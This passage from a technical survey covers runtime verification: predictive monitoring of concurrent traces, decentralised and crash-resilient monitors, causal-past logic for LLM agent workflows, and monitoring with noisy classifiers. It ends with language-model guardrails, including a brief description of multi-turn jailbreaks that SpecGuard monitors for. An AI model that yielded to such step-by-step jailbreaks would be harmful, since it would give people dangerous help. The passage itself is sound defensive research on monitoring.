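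To predict such violations, they consider only the correct reorderings allowed by *trace equivalence*. Two traces are equivalent if repeatedly swapping neighbouring independent events turns one into the other. Events are dependent if they belong to the same thread, use the same lock, or access the same memory and at least one of them writes to it. With this restriction, the violation in the lock version is again missed, because the two threads' lock operations cannot be swapped.

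Even with this restriction, checking an arbitrary finite-state property takes far more work than ordinary monitoring. An ordinary monitor keeps one automaton state, but a predictive monitor must consider every combination of positions the threads could have reached together, such as one thread after its fifth event and another after its three-hundredth. A 1989 algorithm by Bertoni, Mauri and Sabadini stores the possible automaton states for each combination. Its time and memory grow as n^α for n events, where α is the largest number of mutually independent events and typically equals the number of threads. A million events spread evenly over four threads that never synchronise produce about 4 × 10²¹ combinations.

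Some properties cannot be checked in constant memory. For example, if *approve* and *delete* events are independent, a trace can be reordered to strictly alternate between them exactly when the numbers of approvals and deletions differ by at most one. A monitor checking for such a reordering must therefore track this difference, which can grow without limit.

Ang and Mathur avoid this by considering *patterns* of the form "a₁, later a₂, …, later a_d", with any other events in between. They build on an observation from software testing that many concurrency bugs depend on the order of only a few events. For example, the pattern "fetch, later update, later fetch" describes a violation of the Java iterator rule. For the deletion rule, the pattern "*delete*, later *approve*" is too broad because it also matches the harmless trace *approve*, *delete*, *approve*. If one thread grants all approvals,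 however, their order is fixed, and the monitor can look for "*delete*, later the first *approve*" instead.

Three facts make one pass with constant memory possible:

1. To decide whether a chosen set of events can occur in the pattern's order, it is enough to check each pair separately. If the pattern reverses the observed order of two events, no chain of dependent events may lead from the earlier one to the later one. Whenever each reversal is possible alone, all of them are possible together.
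2. The monitor can detect such chains without storing the trace. For each event in a partial match, it keeps an *after set*, the types of later events that must follow it. When a new event arrives that depends on any type in the set, the monitor adds the new event's type.
3. Among partial matches whose events have the same types and arrived in the same order, the monitor needs only the latest. For a pattern of three different events, it stores at most 15 matches, however long the trace is.

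In the flag version, the after set of the *approve* grows to include setting the flag, reading the flag and the *delete*, so the *delete* can't move ahead of the *approve*. Without synchronisation, the *delete* never enters the set, and the monitor reports a violation as soon as the *delete* arrives. The practical implementation, PatternTrack, uses vector clocks because after sets grow large when there are many types of events.

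### Violations found and running times

Ang and Mathur recorded multi-threaded tests of five Java projects. None of the recorded runs contained a violation, but PatternTrack predicted one in each:

| Program | Events | Threads | Predicted violation | PatternTrack | 1989 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logstash-logback-encoder | 587 | 3 | Write to a closed buffer | 23 ms | 64 ms |
| antlrworks | 1,027 | 3 | "play" and "reset" overlap | 76 ms | 379 ms |
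| exp4j | 1,420 | 3 | Insertion during a bulk insertion | 56 ms | 171 ms |
| jfreechart | 2,753 | 3 | Collection changed during iteration | 63 ms | 683 ms |
| zmq-appender | 10,742 | 8 | Map changed during iteration | 168 ms | out of memory |

A predicted match is always feasible, but it may be harmless. In the antlrworks example, the reordering makes the calls overlap. The writes to the list conflict, however, so they keep their original order and the data stay consistent. The match is only a clue to a different run that would damage the data. The jfreechart violation, by contrast, is a real bug that can make the program throw an exception.

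The researchers tested speed on traces of up to 739 million events, using patterns built from randomly chosen events. PatternTrack averaged about half a minute per trace on patterns of three events. With five events, it took up to 51 minutes on one trace, while the 1989 algorithm exhausted 256 GB of memory on every trace longer than ten million events. Both algorithms stop at the first match, so some huge traces took less than a second. Because the patterns were random, these results don't show how many bugs the method finds.

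### What the lower bounds rest on

For a fixed number of threads k and a trace of n events, Mathur and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given pair of events is a predictable race takes polynomial time, at most on the order of k·n^(2(k−1)). With eight threads, this bound grows as n¹⁴, and finding every race can require testing on the order of n² pairs. If the threads' communication forms a tree, as with one server and many clients, the time to test a pair grows only slightly faster than n². Testing a pair takes linear time if the search covers only reorderings that reverse the order of a few conflicting writes or lock acquisitions, and if the number of threads and the complexity of the locking are bounded.

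Several lower bounds suggest that much faster algorithms do not exist, but most depend on unproved assumptions. One of these assumptions is the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture, which concerns finding two lists, among n lists of zeros and ones, that never have a one in the same position. It holds that no algorithm can do this substantially faster than comparing all pairs.

Ang and Mathur use a version with k sets of vectors, and the task is to choose one vector from each set so that every position has a zero in at least one chosen vector. They encode each set as a thread, each vector as a block of events and each zero as an event. The property requires a stretch of the trace that covers all positions in order. A reordering can line up one block from each thread, and it satisfies the property exactly when the vectors for those blocks solve the problem. A predictor substantially faster than n^α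 would therefore solve this problem faster than trying all combinations.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) would have ruled that out. It stated that satisfiability problems in logic essentially require exhaustive search when their clauses are long enough. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) with a faster algorithm. The results on prediction now stand as follows:

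| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time race prediction for unlimited threads (NP-hardness) | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| No race prediction in time f(k)·nᶜ, with c independent of k (W[1]-hardness) | FPT ≠ W[1] | Open, but ETH no longer supports it |
| No race prediction substantially faster than n² for two threads | Orthogonal Vectors conjecture | Open, but SETH no longer supports it |
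| No prediction substantially faster than n^α for all finite-state properties | SETH | Assumption false; a version based on k sets of vectors remains open |
| Linear memory for synchronisation-preserving races | None | Unaffected |

(FPT is the class of problems solvable in time f(k)·nᶜ, and W[1] is a larger class that most researchers believe to be different.)

Lance Fortnow stresses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that a bound does not become false when an assumption behind it fails. The reductions turn satisfiability problems into prediction problems, so a faster satisfiability algorithm does not yield a faster predictor. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

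The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture has not been refuted, but it is a less secure basis for lower bounds than it was in 2020. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two other central hypotheses about polynomial running times, using an algorithm discovered by the AI model Claude. That algorithm does not speed up Orthogonal Vectors, and *The Power of Bidegeneracy for Hypergraph Data Structures* (2026) still derived lower bounds from the conjecture in November 2026.

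### More reorderings in constant memory

Checking for patterns under trace equivalence is fast but misses many correct reorderings. The broadest alternative that keeps all events is *reads-from equivalence*, which preserves only each thread's order and the write from which each read gets its value. Under it, even checking whether two events can be reordered takes more than constant memory. *Coarser Equivalences for Causal Concurrency* (2022) proposes a compromise in which whole groups of events can swap. If two threads each write the same variable and read it back, their individual operations conflict, but the two write-read pairs can swap without changing what either thread reads. Checking whether two events can be reordered then takes only constant memory, but arbitrary finite-state properties still can't be checked this way.

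Farzan and Mathur (2026), in *Parametrizing Reads-From Equivalence for Predictive Monitoring*, limit the rearrangement instead. A *k-sliced reordering* divides the recorded trace into k + 1 subsequences, or slices, and places them one after another, again preserving each thread's order and the write each read gets its value from. In the lock version, k = 1 is enough, with the deleter's events in the first slice and the approver's in the second.

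For any fixed k, a monitor can check every finite-state property in one pass with constant memory. It can run a copy of the property's automaton on each slice from a guessed starting state, then check at the end that each copy ended in the state guessed for the next. The number of guesses depends on k and the automaton, but not on the length of the trace.

Each increase in k adds reorderings, and without a limit on k the method covers all of reads-from equivalence, but any fixed k misses some reorderings. For example, if a trace has 1,000 approvals followed by 1,000 independent deletions, reordering it to alternate strictly, starting with an *approve*, takes 1,000 slices, or k = 999. Farzan and Mathur prove that this kind of limitation is unavoidable, because any method that covers all of trace equivalence has the same memory problem. These theorems don't establish how large k must be to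 expose typical bugs, which is an empirical question.

### Prediction when events are missing

All these guarantees fail if the record omits synchronisation. If the recorder misses the deleter's read of the flag, the flag version looks like the version without synchronisation, and the monitor predicts a violation that can never occur. A missing lock operation can likewise make it appear that two critical sections could overlap. Prediction is more fragile than ordinary monitoring because losing an event that does not appear in the rule can cause a false alarm.

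If the gap is marked, a cautious monitor can avoid moving any event across it or within the period it covers. This prevents false alarms but misses many real violations. *Precise and Maximal Race Detection from Incomplete Traces* (Jeff Huang and Arun Rajagopalan, 2016) is less restrictive. It considers calls to library methods whose internal events the recorder does not capture, and assumes that such a call synchronises with other threads only if the memory it can reach overlaps with memory they use. The monitor could then still move a deletion ahead of an approval across an unrecorded call, if the call uses only data private to its own thread.

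## Monitors that each see only part of a distributed system

Most of the methods so far send the whole record to one monitor, which is not always practical. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, give the example of a seat-belt warning in a car. The rule depends on the car's speed, the pressure sensor in each seat and the state of each belt. Sending every reading to a central monitor would put a constant load on a network that the car also needs for critical functions. They instead give each component its own monitor, and the monitors exchange messages until one of them can determine whether the whole system satisfies the rule.

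Suppose one monitor observes only the approval service and another observes only the storage service. Neither can then report a violation of the deletion rule on its own.

### Rewriting the formula after each event

Bauer and Falcone assume that all components share a clock that divides time into steps, and that a message sent in one step arrives by the next. Their monitors use *formula progression*, which rewrites the formula after each event into what remains to be shown. Write R for the deletion rule. As before, R holds at a step if

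approve ∨ (¬delete ∧ R holds at the next step).

A monitor that sees every event replaces *approve* and *delete* in R with their truth values and simplifies the result. An *approve* turns R into "true", a *delete* turns it into "false", and any other event leaves it unchanged.

A monitor that sees only one component must not treat an event elsewhere as false merely because it did not observe it. It writes Y p instead, meaning "p held one step ago", and leaves the question to a monitor that can answer it. In each step, every monitor does the following:

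1. It joins its own formula and any formulas it has received with "and".
2. It rewrites the result using its current event and its memory of its own past events.
3. If the result is "true" or "false", it reports the verdict.
4. If the result still contains a question about another component's past, it sends the whole formula to a monitor that can answer the oldest such question. It then keeps no formula until it receives a new one.

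For the trace *other*, *delete*, *other*, the two monitors compute:

| Event | Approval monitor's result | Storage monitor's result |
|---|---|---|
| *other* | ¬Y delete ∧ R | Y approve ∨ R |
| *delete* | ¬Y delete ∧ R | Y approve |
| *other* | false | false |

After each of the first two events, the monitors swap formulas. In the second step, the storage monitor receives ¬Y delete ∧ R. It has recorded that no deletion occurred in the first step, so only R remains. The new *delete* reduces R to whether an *approve* occurred in the same step. The approval monitor checks this in the third step, so it detects the violation one step late.

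With n monitors, a verdict arrives at most n steps late, because a formula whose unresolved parts depend on several monitors can be sent to only one of them per step. Each monitor therefore needs to store only its last n events. Any verdict that a single monitor reports is correct for the whole system.

Bauer and Falcone simulated three components and compared their method with a central monitor that receives a message from every component at every step. For formulas of the "precedence" pattern, which includes the deletion rule, their monitors sent an average of 54 messages per run, compared with 672 for the central design. They reached a verdict after 224.7 steps, compared with 224.1. For randomly generated formulas, they sent about a quarter as many messages as the central design.

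These figures count messages regardless of size, and a formula can be much longer than an event. The savings also depend on how often a monitor can reach a result from its own observations. For F(a ∧ b ∧ c), a monitor that observes that c is false can rule out the current step without contacting the others. In the deletion example, both monitors send a formula after every undecided step, so the method saves no messages.

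### One collector, a travelling formula or a fixed tree

In *Organising LTL monitors over distributed systems with a global clock*, Colombo and Falcone distinguish three ways to organise the monitors. In *orchestration*, one node collects all the observations and does the checking. In *migration*, the monitoring task moves from node to node. In *choreography*, the monitors form a network and each does part of the work. For the deletion rule, the storage monitor could report at each step whether a *delete* occurred, and the approval monitor could combine these reports with its own observations.

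*On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications Semantics, Properties, Analysis, and Simulation* (El-Hokayem and Falcone, 2018) compares versions of all three that use automata instead of rewriting temporal formulas. For each recent step and each automaton state, a monitor stores a Boolean expression describing the observations that would lead to that state. If information arrives up to δ steps late, these expressions have a total size of at most δ²·|Q|·L, where |Q| is the number of states and L is the length of the longest transition condition, so doubling the delay can quadruple the memory.

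For n components, the worst cases are:

| Organisation | Delay in steps | Messages per step | Size of a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | Constant | n − 1 | One component's observations |
| Travelling formula | Up to n − 1 | One per formula in circulation | Grows as n² for each formula in circulation |
| Tree | Depth of the tree, but up to the whole trace for some formulas | One per link | Constant |

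El-Hokayem and Falcone also simulated the three designs on random formulas and traces. The averages for six components and one of their four types of random trace were:

| Organisation | Delay in steps | Messages per step | Data per step (approximate bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | 0.70 | 6.98 | 96 |
| Travelling formula | 1.82 | 0.53 | 133 |
| Tree | 2.59 | 5.80 | 52 |

The travelling formula needed by far the fewest messages but the most data, because each message carried the stored expressions. Its data use varied widely, and on another type of trace the average was only 56 bytes. The table's figures are for a formula that travels to the component that can evaluate its oldest unresolved part. When the formula instead visited the components in a fixed rotation, the delay rose to 2.82 steps and the data to 210 bytes. *Efficient Decentralized LTL Monitoring Framework Using Tableau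 Technique* (2018) also uses a rotation, but orders the processes by how much each contributes to the formula.

A tree can work very badly if the formula is split in the wrong places. El-Hokayem and Falcone tested six rules on Chiron, a user-interface system that they divided into four components. On traces of 279 events, the tree's average delay exceeded 100 steps for two rules. For a third rule, which has the same precedence pattern as the deletion rule, the tree was faster than the travelling formula.

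Splitting a formula among monitors can even make a verdict impossible. The formula GF a ∧ ¬GF a is a contradiction, so a single monitor can report a violation immediately. But no finite trace decides either half, so a tree that gives each half to a different monitor would never reach a verdict.

### When monitors run at their own pace and may crash

All three designs rely on messages arriving. El-Hokayem and Falcone allow messages to arrive out of order but assume that none are lost. If only one formula is travelling between monitors and the one holding it crashes, no monitor will ever reach a verdict.

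*Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) keeps the shared clock but allows asynchronous messages. Its goal is for at least one monitor to detect each violation or satisfaction. *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*, by Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, removes the clock and also allows any number of monitors to crash. Whenever the system enters a new state, each monitor samples some of the propositions, writes them to a shared memory and reads what the others have written so far. It may repeat this exchange a fixed number of times before it must emit a verdict. It can't wait for the others because it can't distinguish a slow monitor from a crashed one.

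The monitors start with the four verdicts described earlier, in which "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated" replace "unknown". For these two provisional verdicts, a monitor assigns unknown propositions a default value, which here is "false".

Asynchronous monitors that may crash cannot always agree on one verdict, so "consistent" has a weaker meaning here. The monitors are consistent if a fixed table maps the set of verdicts they emit to the verdict that a central monitor with all their observations would give. The mapping does not depend on which monitor emitted each verdict or when.

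Four verdicts are enough for the deletion rule. After an unapproved *delete*, the last monitor to read the memory sees everything the others wrote and reports "violated". A faster monitor may have seen only the *delete* and reported "presumably violated", or seen only the absence of an *approve* and reported "presumably satisfied". The table can therefore rank definite verdicts first and "presumably violated" next.

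This fails for a rule with two kinds of request, each of which needs its own acknowledgement:

| What has happened | First monitor sees | Second monitor sees | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 and its acknowledgement | Request 1 | Both events | presumably satisfied |
| Request 1, its acknowledgement and request 2 | All three events | Request 1 and its acknowledgement | presumably violated |

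In both rows, the first monitor outputs "presumably violated" and the second outputs "presumably satisfied". Since the verdicts are the same but the correct answers differ, no table that maps sets of verdicts to answers can be right in both cases.

### How many verdicts a property needs

The better-informed monitor is right in both rows, so Bonakdarpour and colleagues attach a degree of certainty to each provisional verdict. The degree is the largest number of times the verdict could have flipped as the monitor gathered the facts it now has. With no information, the verdict on the two-request rule is "presumably satisfied". Request 1 changes it to "presumably violated", the acknowledgement of request 1 changes it back, and request 2 makes it "presumably violated" again, which is the third flip. The verdicts have degrees 1 and 2 in the first row, and 3 and 2 in the second. In each row, the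 verdict with the higher degree is correct.

The *alternation number* ℓ of a formula is the largest number of flips possible within one state. For the two-request rule it is 4, since the second acknowledgement causes one more flip. Using every degree from 0 to ℓ would take 2ℓ + 4 verdicts. Bonakdarpour and colleagues reduce this to 2⌈ℓ/2⌉ + 4 by also ranking "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated" within each degree, so that one degree can cover two flips. For the two-request rule, this reduces the number of verdicts from 12 to 8.

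Some formulas need nearly that many verdicts. For every positive even ℓ, there is a formula with alternation number ℓ that a group of more than ℓ monitors cannot check consistently using only ℓ verdicts. This remains true even if the monitors have unlimited memory and extra rounds of communication.

The proof uses an earlier result about elections. Each process receives the name of one candidate and the name of one winner. Together, the processes must signal whether every winner was a candidate and whether the number of different winners is between 1 and k. More than 2k asynchronous processes that may crash cannot do this with 2k or fewer possible answers. Bonakdarpour and colleagues translate candidates into requests and winners into acknowledgements, so monitors that worked with too few verdicts could also solve the election problem with too few answers, which the earlier result rules out.

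Several premises limit what these results mean in practice:

- All working monitors finish sampling, communicating and answering before the system changes state again. Bonakdarpour and colleagues acknowledge that a fast system may not allow this.
- Consistency is required only for states during which no monitor crashes.
- A crashed monitor stops permanently, and no monitor ever gives false information.
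- The central monitor used for comparison has only the observations of the working monitors.

Because of the last premise, a consistent verdict can still be wrong about the original trace, although the definite verdicts remain sound. If the only monitor that observes approvals has crashed, the verdict for every later *delete* without a recorded approval is "presumably violated", even if someone approved the deletion.

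The usual four verdicts would be enough if there were known limits on how long messages and computations take. A monitor could then treat a longer silence as a crash, and the surviving monitors could exchange information until they all had the same observations. With at most f crashes, f + 1 rounds of exchange are sufficient. If no monitor could crash and every message arrived, the monitors could wait for each other even without time limits.

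With reliable broadcast alone, a monitor still can't tell whether another message is on its way. Reliable broadcast ensures that a message delivered to one working monitor eventually reaches all of them, but it sets no deadline.

### Decisions based on the visible past

Sometimes one component must decide before anyone can judge the whole system. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) considers a group of large language model agents that review a code change. One agent runs tests, another looks for security problems and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge the change. The committer can use only events in its *causal past*, meaning those that precede its decision in Lamport's happened-before order.

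Causal Past Logic (CPL) expresses conditions on this visible history. It builds on PT-DTL, a logic from 2004, and has four main constructs:

- @A(φ) holds if φ holds at the latest visible event of agent A.
- @A.x is the value of the variable x at that event.
- Y φ holds if φ held at the same agent's previous event.
- φ S ψ ("since") holds if ψ held at some event of the agent, up to and including the current one, and φ has held at every event after it.

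The committer's condition on the tests is:

@TestRunner.candidate = candidate ∧ @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

The first part of the condition checks that the test result is for the version now up for merging. The second part requires that the test passed and that the committer has seen no failure or restart since. If a later test has failed but the message reporting it is still in transit, the condition holds and the committer may merge. The condition is evaluated correctly, but it covers only events the committer could have learned about.

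This suits the deletion rule. The storage agent could delete only if an *approve* is in its causal past. Every *approve* it sees there occurred before the deletion, so late or lost messages cannot cause an unapproved deletion. At worst, the agent keeps waiting after approval has already been given.

Conditions about the absence of events are less safe. If no event of agent A is visible, @A(φ) is false, so its negation is true. If approvals could be withdrawn, the condition "no withdrawal is visible" would allow a deletion while news of a withdrawal was still in transit.

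To evaluate these conditions, each agent keeps a vector clock, the truth value of each part of each condition at every agent's latest visible event, and any variables the conditions need. It attaches all this to its messages, and the receiver copies only the entries that are newer than its own, so an older message that arrives late cannot overwrite newer entries. If a message is lost, the next one from the same agent carries information at least as recent.

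Bollig proves that the computed values always match the logic's definition, and checked the core of the proof in the proof assistant Lean. But this way of sharing information depends on how often the agents communicate. Bonakdarpour and colleagues note that earlier monitors that attach their data to a system's own messages can miss violations if the processes rarely exchange messages.

Bollig implemented CPL in ZipperGen, a framework for coordinating such agents. Checking the full code-review condition took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, excluding the time to encode and send the data, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test with 16 simple conditions, the added data grew from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes as the number of agents increased from 2 to 32.

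In a small test of whether AI can write these conditions, the coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, wrote two workflows from short descriptions, three times each. All six final versions gave the expected results. In one run, Codex first placed "since" outside the @ operator, which applied the condition to the wrong agent's history, but its own tests exposed the mistake.

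## Propositions judged by noisy sensors or classifiers

A monitor can receive a complete, correctly ordered trace that still contains errors, because the truth values of propositions often come from sensors or classifiers that make mistakes. For example, a system might use a camera and a neural network to detect whether a pedestrian is ahead, or a language model to classify whether the message "fine by me" approves a deletion. A temporal formula combines many of these fallible outputs into one verdict.

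### How small errors grow

Suppose a vehicle's perception system reports "safe" in each of 100 frames, and each report is correct with probability 0.99. The probability that the vehicle was safe throughout depends on how the errors are related:

| How errors occur | Probability that all 100 reports are correct |
|---|---|
| All frames are right or wrong together | 0.99 |
| Errors fill whole blocks of ten frames, and the blocks are independent | 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 |
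| Every frame is independent | 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 |
| Exactly one frame in each 100 is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them | 0 |

If nothing is known about the dependence, the answer can be anything from 0 to 0.99. The accuracy per frame is the same in every row, so measuring it alone can't distinguish the rows.

An "always" property fails if a single frame is unsafe, so every report has to be right. One false report is enough to satisfy an "eventually" property. If a detector wrongly reports an event in 1% of frames and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of wrongly reporting the event at least once in 100 frames.

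The deletion rule has this second weakness. Suppose a classifier mistakes a fraction f of ordinary messages for approvals. After one such mistake, the monitor moves permanently to "satisfied" and misses any unapproved deletion that follows. With independent errors, the probability of missing it is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ after n ordinary messages:

| False approvals | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
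|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Engineers often accept a detection only if it lasts for several frames. With independent errors of 1%, the chance of two false detections in a row somewhere in 100 frames is only about 1%. But this requirement helps much less when errors persist. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a shadow that looks like a pedestrian in one frame will probably look like one in the next. A hidden Markov model can represent such persistent errors if its states include their causes.

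### Propositions that a monitor cannot tell apart

Some instruments are reliable except that they confuse particular things with each other. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) groups propositions into classes whose members the monitor cannot distinguish. Its example is a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. The monitor sometimes cannot tell a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or one type of radiation from another.

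For each class, the monitor receives "true" if all the propositions in the class are true, "false" if all are false, and no value if they differ. It therefore receives no value for a barrel with a cut but no stain. An ordinary monitor treats a missing proposition as false, so in this example it wrongly concludes that the rover found an intact barrel and moved on to the next one.

The new monitor allows for a third outcome, in which the formula's truth value stays undefined. Its verdict depends on which outcomes are still possible:

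| Verdict | Can be satisfied | Can be violated | Can stay undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfied | yes | no | no |
| violated | no | yes | no |
| undefined | no | no | yes |
| unknown, but never violated | yes | no | yes |
| unknown, but never satisfied | no | yes | yes |
| unknown | yes | yes | yes |

These verdicts separate the two reasons for "unknown" described at the start. Suppose a classifier cannot distinguish an approval from an acknowledgement such as "got it". If either arrives, the verdict on the deletion rule is "unknown, but never violated", because the monitor can no longer prove that no approval came before a deletion. If a *delete* follows, the verdict becomes "undefined", and no later event can change it.

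Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever their monitor reports "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with perfect information would report the same. But the method is imprecise. When the class of cuts and stains has no value, exactly one of the two must be present, so "cut or stain" is true. The monitor still leaves it undefined because it replaces both propositions with the same symbol. The sets of candidate events that an access proxy produces would preserve this information.

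The monitor can also use a limited budget to tell the members of a class apart, for example by switching on another sensor. It scores each class by how much the formula depends on the class's members, then chooses the set of classes with the highest total score that fits the budget. A "reactive" version chooses again after each time window, ignoring the parts of the formula that it has already decided.

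In one example, separating cuts from stains uses 2 units, separating the types of radiation uses 3, and the budget is 3. The rule has two halves joined by "or", one about cuts and one about gamma radiation, so the monitor must refute both to prove a violation. It does so by examining radiation in the first window and cuts in the second, and would have missed the violation in the reverse order. The two classes had equal scores, and radiation came first only because the tie-break favours the larger class.

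All of this assumes that the instrument's only mistakes are the listed confusions. A camera that occasionally misses a cut altogether could still cause a wrong definite verdict.

### Measurements with a known maximum error

Errors don't accumulate in the same way when an instrument measures a quantity with bounded error. Signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on continuous signals, can express how strongly a signal satisfies a formula as a number. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) calls this number the robustness. For a condition g > 0, the robustness is the value of g. Robustness values combine like the time margins of Silvetti and colleagues, so "always" takes the smallest value over time and "eventually" the largest. The formula holds if its robustness is positive and fails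 if it is negative.

Suppose a car must stay more than 2 metres from a pedestrian, and its distance readings may be off by up to 0.5 metres. If the smallest reading is 2.8, the measured robustness is 0.8 and the true value lies between 0.3 and 1.3, so the verdict is "satisfied". If the smallest reading is 2.3, the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.8 and the verdict is "unknown". The width of the interval is the same for a hundred readings or a million, because taking a minimum does not magnify errors. (Between readings, the monitor again needs a limit on how fast the distance can change.)

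Combining intervals can lose information, as can combining truth values with Kleene's tables. A reading of 0.5 ± 1 leaves "x > 0 or x < 1" undecided, although every number satisfies that formula.

The method also doesn't help when the instrument misclassifies something. If a detector misses the pedestrian, there is no distance to put an interval around. Cairoli and colleagues note that true-or-false propositions commonly receive a robustness of plus or minus infinity, so one wrong label can move the result from one extreme to the other. If the limit of 0.5 metres holds only 99% of the time, the earlier calculation for 100 frames also applies here.

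### Probabilities and confidence scores in formulas

Some logics attach a probability to each proposition. It then matters where the probability stands in the formula:

- always (P(safe) ≥ 0.99)
- P(always safe) ≥ 0.99

The 100 frames satisfy the first formula under every pattern of errors in the table, but they satisfy the second only if all frames are right or wrong together. The first is easier to monitor because a monitor can judge each step alone. To guarantee the second without knowing how errors depend on each other, an engineer can divide the permitted error of 1% equally among the 100 frames, which requires each report to be correct with probability 0.9999.

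Temporal logics for object detectors use the detector's own confidence scores. In timed quality temporal logic (TQTL), a formula can range over the objects in a frame and refer to each object's class and score. For example, a rule could require that an object labelled "cyclist" with a score above 0.8 keep that label, with a score of at least 0.6, for the next five frames. Such a rule can expose flickering labels without hand-labelled video, but a detector that misses the cyclist in every frame also satisfies the rule.

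A score of 0.8 is a probability only if the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the judgements with that score are correct. Engineers can check this by binning labelled examples by score, as in the Mars rover experiment. If only 60% of the judgements scored 0.8 are correct, the monitor should use 0.6.

The probability that a detected event is real depends on how common the event is. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of approvals and mistakes 1% of other messages for approvals. If half the test messages are approvals, a message labelled *approve* has a 99% chance of being one. If only one message in 1,000 is an approval, that chance falls to 9%. A calibration measured on a balanced test set can therefore be badly wrong in use. Even perfectly calibrated scores for single frames don't give the probability of "always safe", because they contain no information about dependence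 between frames.

### A bound from calibration data

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound on future ones, without a model of how the instrument fails. For the distance sensor, it could work as follows:

1. Record n trips on which the true distances are known.
2. Give each trip a score, here the largest error of the sensor during that trip.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. To allow a failure rate of α, take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound.

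On a new trip, the largest error stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that all orderings of the n + 1 trips are equally likely. The new trip's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. With 99 recorded trips and α = 1%, the bound is the largest recorded score, and the new trip's score exceeds it with probability at most 1/100.

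If this bound is 0.5 metres, the monitor can use it in the robustness interval, and the probability that it issues a wrong definite verdict on a new trip is at most 1%. Because each trip has a single score, the errors within a trip may depend on each other in any way. A bound for single frames would be much harder to use. Covering 100 frames would require a failure rate of 0.01% per frame, which takes at least 9,999 labelled frames, and successive frames of one video are not exchangeable.

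Cairoli and colleagues apply conformal prediction to neural networks that predict whether a system's current state will lead to a violation. The networks replace a model checker that is too slow to run during operation. The method also identifies unreliable predictions that the monitor should reject. Conformal prediction's guarantee holds even for a poor network, but the predictions are then less informative.

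The guarantee is an average over all trips, so the failure rate can differ widely between types of trip. If 90% of trips are by day and the bound never fails on them, it can fail on 10% of night trips and still hold on 99% of all trips. If the operator later drives only at night, the failure rate rises from 1% to 10%. The calculation does not reveal this increase, because the calibration data and the bound stay the same.

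Cairoli and colleagues define their networks' error relative to a chosen distribution of states, which may be uniform or reflect the states the system visits. A guarantee calibrated on uniformly chosen states doesn't automatically hold for the visited ones. A monitor that intervenes can also shift the distribution, since it changes what the system does next. An attacker who adapts each message to the previous replies deliberately violates exchangeability.

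### Language models that label events

When the trace is a conversation, a language model can label the events while an ordinary monitor checks their order. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando argues for combining the two because language models recognise patterns well but make errors and lack formal guarantees.

TemporalGuard, from *Temporal guardrails for LLM conversations* (Cohen and colleagues, 2026), enforces rules on a conversation up to the current turn. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its language as a past-time temporal logic. Future messages do not affect whether a past-time rule holds at the current turn, so if the rule is written correctly, a wrong answer can come only from a wrong label.

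In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) tested this division of labour with a system called TRAC. After each step, a language model determines which propositions hold, and TRAC updates the formula by progression, as Bauer and Falcone's monitors do. They compared TRAC with language models that judged whole logs directly. The logs came from AI agents that delivered packages, prepared meals or carried out science tasks in text-based simulations, under rules such as "package 1 must arrive before package 3".

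Over 40 runs for each method, TRAC was the most accurate in all three simulations. Even with small models as labellers, it outperformed much larger models that judged alone, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges perfect labels did not reliably improve their results, so recognising the events was not their only difficulty.

A second experiment tested temporal reasoning alone, using artificial traces in which the labels were obvious. The models had to decide whether an event A occurred and was later followed by an event B. The accuracy of smaller models began to fall when the events were about 10 steps apart and dropped nearly to chance at longer distances. The largest models handled this rule well at distances of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy declined in the same way on a more complex rule. The models were from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

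The comparison is weaker evidence of how accurate the labels would be in real conversations, because each simulation has an exact internal state from which a program can compute the correct labels, whereas people may disagree about whether "fine by me" is an approval. TRAC's soundness theorem assumes a labeller that never assigns a wrong proposition and never misses a relevant one. To handle imperfect labels, Alamdari and colleagues provide a version that resets after a violation and continues monitoring. Under the deletion rule, resetting limits the effect of a missed approval, but it does not correct a false *approve*, which produces no violation and so does not trigger a reset.

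### Choosing what the classifier should judge

The choice of propositions affects how errors combine. In *SpecGuard*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) monitor conversations for jailbreaks, in which a user leads a model step by step into giving harmful help. They argue against a proposition such as "this is a jailbreak", because the formula would only repeat the classifier's verdict. Propositions based on particular words are no better, since a paraphrase can change their truth values.

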